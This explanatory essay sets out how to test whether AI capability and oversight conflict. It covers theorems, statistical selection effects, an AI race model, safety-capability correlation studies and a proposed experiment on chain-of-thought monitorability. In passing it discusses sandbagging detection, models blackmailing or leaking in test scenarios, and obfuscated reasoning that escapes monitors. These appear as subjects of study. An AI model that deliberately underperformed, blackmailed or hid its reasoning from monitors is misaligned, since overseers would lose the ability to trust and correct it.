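A claim that capability and oversight conflict can rest on a proof or on data, and the two need different tests. A correct proof may not apply to the systems people care about, and a real pattern in the data may have a cause other than capability.

### Testing a theorem

Theorems often use everyday words in unusual senses, so it helps to replace those words with their definitions. For example, Panigrahy and Sharan call a system accurate only if it never errs, so their claim that no AI can be accurate, trusted and human-level is much less alarming than it sounds.

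Capability also has to appear in the theorem as a variable. One way to check is to imagine a system twice as capable and see whether anything in the formula changes. Nothing in Nayebi's bound on communication changes, so the bound can't show that oversight gets harder as systems improve. Sometimes capability enters only through an extra assumption, as in Yao's argument, and that assumption needs its own evidence.

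The next test is whether the proof still holds when "never" is replaced with "at most once in a thousand". The proof that no checker can judge every program correctly doesn't rule out a checker that is right about nearly all the programs people run. Other theorems weaken gradually. Kleinberg and colleagues' fairness result, for example, rules out less as the tolerance grows. Gradual results are more useful because people can work out how much tolerance they would need.

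The remaining test is to drop the theorem's assumptions one at a time and try to build a system it doesn't apply to. The halting problem doesn't apply to programs with a step limit, and a program with a very high limit loses almost nothing useful. Thornley's agents with gaps in their preferences avoid his theorems but may collect fewer coins. If every system that avoids a theorem gives up a lot of capability, there is a practical trade-off even though the theorem doesn't state one.

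### Testing a claim from data

Whether a study finds a trade-off can depend on the measure it uses, so researchers who choose the measure after seeing the results could report either answer. *Safety, or Just Capability?* (Wang, Han and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models that are good at judging records of other agents' work also avoid blackmail and leaks in fictional scenarios. Across the same 18 models, and after adjusting for general knowledge, the correlation was +0.41 when judgement was scored by the share of harmless records that a model recognised as harmless, and −0.46 when it was scored by the share of unsafe records that the model flagged.

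Researchers should therefore fix the measures, models and analysis in advance. A prediction made in advance also helps, such as Young's that the accidental part of the alignment tax shrinks as models grow. A good measure also shouldn't reward a useless checker. On the same set of records, a model that calls everything unsafe gets 0.69 on the usual score, higher than five of the 21 real models that Wang and colleagues tested.

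Comparing systems at equal capability and equal cost shows whether something other than capability affects oversight. Suppose two systems both solve 70% of their tasks at £1 a task, but the same checker catches 85% of one system's faults and 60% of the other's. Capability can't explain that difference. If their costs differed, the first system might be spending more on computing, like the small models that reasoned for longer in OpenAI's tests.

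To find out what explains such a difference, researchers have to change one feature at a time, such as the model's size or training data, and keep everything else the same. This is an intervention in Woodward's sense. Comparing two successive commercial models, such as Sol and Astra, is a poor substitute.

The comparison then needs repeating on other models. Wang and colleagues' early results, from seven models, suggested a trade-off between recognising harmless records and not carrying out harmful tasks, with a correlation of −0.64. With 18 models, the correlation was +0.02. When they picked seven of the 18 at random, a quarter of the picks gave a correlation of at least 0.5 in either direction, about as often as unrelated scores would. Even 18 models isn't many, and leaving out a single developer's models could move the correlation as low as −0.22 or as high as +0.39.

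#### One system that is better on both counts

Suppose ten AI designs have capability scores of 10, 20 and so on up to 100. Checkers catch 95% of the faults in the weakest design, and the rate falls by 5 percentage points with each step up, reaching 50% for the strongest. Then somebody builds a system that scores 90, and checkers catch 95% of its faults, compared with 55% for the old design with the same score.

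This one system refutes the claim that no system can beat the old frontier, provided that other people can reproduce the result. It does not refute the claim that detection tends to fall as capability rises. In the best straight-line fit to all eleven designs, detection still falls by about 3.6 percentage points for every 10 points of capability, compared with 5 before. The slope describes designs on average, so it takes many exceptions to flatten it.

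A search that finds no better system is only weak evidence that the frontier is fixed, though a more thorough search gives stronger evidence.

### How selection creates a false trade-off

Suppose engineers have drawn up 100 designs, and capability has nothing to do with how easy a design is to oversee.

| | Easy to oversee | Hard to oversee |
|---|---|---|
| High capability | 25 | 25 |
| Low capability | 25 | 25 |

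Companies drop the 25 designs that are low-capability and hard to oversee, because nobody wants them. Among the 75 they release, all 25 low-capability designs are easy to oversee, but only 25 of the 50 high-capability ones are. The correlation between capability and ease of oversight goes from 0 to −0.5, although no design has changed. Statisticians call this Berkson's paradox. Someone who studied only the released designs might wrongly warn engineers that a more capable design is likely to be harder to oversee.

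Whether a false trade-off appears depends on why companies drop designs. If they drop every design with low capability, 50 remain and half of those are easy to oversee, so no trade-off appears. A false one appears when companies keep some low-capability designs because they are easy to oversee, for example when a hospital will buy a weaker system that its staff can check. Researchers can guard against this by including abandoned designs and unreleased versions in their data.

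Selection can also happen inside a test. Guan, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Open Sourcing Monitorability Evaluations*, re-examined an OpenAI training run in which monitorability had seemed to fall. The test measured how well a monitor could detect sandbagging, in which a model deliberately gives wrong answers. It compared the model's answers with and without a hint, and kept the questions on which the hint seemed to produce more wrong answers. A hint that has no effect will still appear to work on nearly half the questions by chance. Late in training the hints had almost no effect, so the monitor was looking for sandbagging among ordinary mistakes, and its score fell.

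The team now uses 60% of the answers to choose the questions and the other 40% to calculate the score. Under the new rule, too few questions qualified after about step 600 to report a score, so the run no longer provides evidence of a fall.

### What a race selects

Competition affects which designs companies develop and release. *Racing to the precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2016; first circulated in 2013) presents a simple model of this, in which n teams race to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a random skill level c between 0 and μ and chooses a level of precaution s between 0 and 1. The team with the highest c − s wins. Its AI succeeds with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster. A success is worth 1 to the winner and 1 − e to every other team, where e is the enmity between teams. A disaster is worth 0 to everyone.

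Suppose no team knows anyone's skill, including its own. If a team reduces its precautions by a small amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/μ. Winning is worth s × e more than losing to an equally careful rival, so the expected gain is ε × se/μ. But the team would have won 1/n of the time anyway, and in those cases it has added ε to the risk of disaster, for an expected loss of ε/n. The gain and loss balance when

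s = μ/(en),

or s = 1 if the formula gives more than 1. The next table uses this formula, and the corresponding ones for teams that know more, to work out the chance of disaster when μ = 2.

| Teams | Enmity | Nobody knows any team's skill | Each team knows its own | Everyone knows everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| 2 | 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 20% | 44% | 45% |
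| 5 | 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

The technology is the same in every row, but the chance of disaster ranges from 0% to 67%. Released systems can therefore lack precautions because of rivalry, even when engineers could have built them in.

The model can't be used as evidence that precautions slow a team down, because that assumption is built into the score c − s. If we score the 100 designs this way, with 1 for high and 0 for low, the 25 that are capable and hard to oversee rank first. If companies released only those, every leading system would be hard to oversee, even though another 25 designs were equally capable and easy to oversee.

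A comparison between teams can even suggest the opposite of the trade-off each team faces. When each team knows only its own skill, the more skilled teams take more precautions, because they can do so and still have a good chance of winning. With five teams and an enmity of 1, a team with a skill of 1 chooses s = 0.2, and a team with a skill of 2 chooses s = 0.4. Yet every team would improve its chance of winning by being less careful.

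Some of the model's results depend heavily on its set-up. Armstrong and colleagues found that teams are safest when they know nothing about anyone's skill. But *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) describes a newer model, by Fudenberg and Koh, in which hidden capabilities make it harder for two firms to keep to a slower pace.

*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) reports that, among people playing a simplified race, unsafe choices depended more on the state of the competition than on the level of risk or the players' attitudes to risk. If developers behave the same way, how carefully they build a system could depend on whether they are ahead or behind at the time. A study that ignored this could mistake an effect of the race for an effect of capability.

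### Correlating safety scores with capability

Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) made an early attempt in *Safetywashing* to measure how safety scores change with capability across many models. They suspected that many safety tests actually measured capability, which would let a company present a more capable model as a safer one.

They combined the results of 26 chat models on 12 capability tests into one capability score. The weights came from principal component analysis, which finds the combination of tests on which the models differ most. The score captured about 71% of the variation in the results. They then ranked the models by capability and by each safety test, and calculated how closely the two rankings agreed. A correlation of 100% means the same order, and −100% means the reverse. For comparison, the capability tests had an average correlation of 67.5% with each other.

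| Safety test (a higher score means safer) | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|
| QuALITY: questions about long texts | 88.8% |
| ETHICS: recognising everyday moral considerations | 82.2% |
| TruthfulQA: avoiding common misconceptions | 81.2% |
| Resisting jailbreaks (prompts meant to get round a model's safeguards) written by people | −31.4% |
| Sycophancy: not repeating the answer a user prefers | −66.8% |
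| Biosecurity: lacking knowledge useful for biological weapons | −87.5% |

About half of the safety tests were closely tied to capability. On the biosecurity and sycophancy tests, safety scores fell as capability rose, which looks like a trade-off. The biosecurity result is nearly true by definition, because the test counts knowledge as unsafe and more capable models know more. The sycophancy result is more interesting, because nothing in the definition of capability requires a model to flatter people.

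The choice of measure made a large difference here too. Calibration is how well a model's confidence matches how often it is right. One measure of calibration had a correlation of only 20.1% with accuracy, while another, the Brier score, had a correlation of 95.5%. The Brier score also rewards a model for being right, so a more accurate model can score better without being better calibrated.

None of this measures oversight, even though researchers use QuALITY in oversight experiments. Answering more questions correctly doesn't by itself make a model easier to supervise. Ren and colleagues left out transparency because it had no well-established tests at the time.

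#### Objections and replies

adamk, Ren and colleagues (2024), in *The Bitter Lesson for AI Safety Research*, summarised the results on LessWrong, where a commenter called shash42 objected that the correlations describe past models more than the tests. Capable models tend to be newer, and their developers may have done more safety work on them. If future developers remove dangerous knowledge from their strongest models, the biosecurity correlation could become positive. A researcher could also lower a correlation by including more models that have had special safety training.

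adamk agreed that the correlations don't show a causal connection and depend on which models researchers include. He thought the method made most sense for models built with the same mix of techniques, or even from one family, and defended it as a practical first step towards learning which safety problems will persist as models grow. This concession limits what the numbers can support. Like the 75 released designs, the 26 models are a sample that developers' choices produced.

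Another commenter, nostalgebraist, pointed out that a correlation doesn't show how much a score changes. If every model scores between 80 and 81 on a safety test, capability could determine their ranking perfectly and still make almost no difference to safety. adamk accepted that variation between models matters, so a study should report how much scores change as well as the correlation.

#### Later studies

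Newer studies have mostly found weaker relations. *PropensityBench* (2025), which measures how inclined models are to act unsafely, found a correlation of only about 0.10 between safety and general capability. Gemini 2.5 Pro, one of the most capable models, was among the least safe, while Claude 4 Sonnet was also very capable but much safer than most models rated more capable.

*HEARSAYBENCH* (2026) compares models within the same family, which reduces some of the differences between developers. Claude Opus 4.8 scored 0.71 points higher than Claude Sonnet 4.6 on capability but 0.09 points lower on avoiding harm. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 0.61 points higher than Gemini 3 Flash on capability and 0.11 points higher on avoiding harm. In both cases, a large gain in capability came with hardly any change in safety.

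Wang and colleagues found a correlation of −0.44 between general knowledge and avoiding blackmail and leaks across 21 models. In a larger set of 40, the correlation was −0.16. The uncertainty in the difference between these correlations includes zero, so the larger set doesn't show that the first result was a fluke, only that 21 models were too few to settle the matter.

These studies are about how models behave, but a well-behaved model can still be hard to check. To test whether capability weakens oversight, researchers need to measure what a checker can detect.

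### A test of whether monitorability falls with capability

The following design could test whether a model's chain of thought becomes less informative to a monitor as the model becomes more capable. It would be expensive, so it would have to use models much smaller than the leading ones.

Three developers each train ordinary and looped Transformers in four sizes, using their own data. That gives six series of four models, or 24 in all. The developers train each model twice, from different random starting points, to show how much the results vary by chance. They also save versions of each model from several stages of training, to separate capability from size. Nobody drops a model because its results are disappointing.

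The test measures capability as the share of tasks a model solves within a fixed computing budget, using tasks unrelated to those in the monitoring tests. It measures monitorability with OpenAI's score, for which Guan and colleagues have released code and most of their test data. The main monitor comes from a fourth developer and stays the same for every model. A second monitor is always about as capable as the model it watches, to show whether better monitors can make up for any added difficulty in monitoring better models.

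**Comparisons.** All models do one fixed set of tasks. They also do a second set, adjusted for each model so that it solves about half, because a model may stop writing out its reasoning on tasks that have become easy for it. The researchers compare models of different capability within each series, and then models of equal capability and equal cost across series. They also compare the ordinary and looped versions from the same developer, which differ only in architecture.

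Before running the tests, the researchers publish their analysis plan and state how large a fall would matter, for example 0.05 between the least and most capable model in a series. If capability made no difference, each series would be as likely to slope up as down, and the chance of all six sloping down would be 1 in 64. The real chance is somewhat higher because two series from the same developer share training data.

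Afterwards, a separate team gets a budget and a prize for building a model that beats the best ones on both counts.

| Result | What it favours |
|---|---|
| Monitorability falls in all six series, on both sets of tasks and with both monitors. Models of equal capability and cost are about equally monitorable, and the prize team fails | A law, which would then need a proof |
| Monitorability falls in most series, but the fall disappears or reverses with one architecture, with the adjusted tasks or with better monitors | A tendency |
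| Some series slope up and others down, and the average change is close to zero with little uncertainty | Neither |
| The average change is close to zero, but with too much uncertainty to rule out a fall of 0.05 | No verdict |

Even the first result would show only that a regularity has survived some changes in technology. It could still fail in a new architecture, and the results for small models might not carry over to large ones. But two groups who disagree about the claim could accept this table in advance, so that neither could explain away the result later.

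### What outsiders can't check

Outsiders could run part of this test on models with public weights, but for the most capable commercial models they depend on what the developers disclose. Davies and Bearman propose five indicators that developers should report, and in late 2026 they checked what OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind had published on each.

| Indicator | Use in the test | Disclosure by the three companies |
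|---|---|---|
| Access for qualified outsiders to the raw chain of thought and details of the architecture | Repeating the measurements and separating the effect of architecture | Partial |
| Naturalness: how easily people can follow the text, from 0 to 4 | Finding out whether the monitor fails because the text is unreadable | Partial |
| Faithfulness: whether the text reflects the model's actual reasoning | Finding out whether the monitor fails because the text is misleading | Partial |
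| Detection: the share of harmful behaviour that gets past the monitor | Measuring oversight directly | Partial |
| Uplift: how much better a monitor does with the chain of thought than with actions alone | Measuring what would be lost if the text became uninformative | Full |

Even full disclosure on uplift doesn't allow a fair comparison, because the companies use different tasks, conditions and measures. OpenAI's public test suite leaves out tests that rely on private or restricted data. Access to the raw text is the most important of the five, because outsiders can't check the results on the others without it. Several developers have already shared raw chains of thought with METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, for a pilot study.

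With all five indicators, outsiders could track a decline in monitorability from one model to the next, but they couldn't tell whether training or greater capability had caused it. Davies and Bearman chose the five from 21 candidates, mostly preferring indicators that measure monitorability directly to ones that track its causes. They call training pressure on the chain of thought the best-documented cause of obfuscated reasoning, but they left out a measure of its strength because outsiders can't verify it and companies consider it highly sensitive.

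Ryan Greenblatt and colleagues propose that developers report a model's "opaque serial depth", the length of the longest computation it can do without writing any readable intermediate steps. This would help separate the effect of architecture from that of capability. If two equally capable models differed in both opaque serial depth and monitorability, architecture would be a more likely explanation than capability for the difference in monitorability.

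The indicators also leave out designs that a company tried and abandoned. Researchers would need data on those designs to rule out a false trade-off like the one among the 75 released designs. Davies and Bearman recommend that evaluators working inside the companies repeat their audit with deeper access. Those evaluators could also ask for the monitorability results of unreleased models and why those models weren't released.
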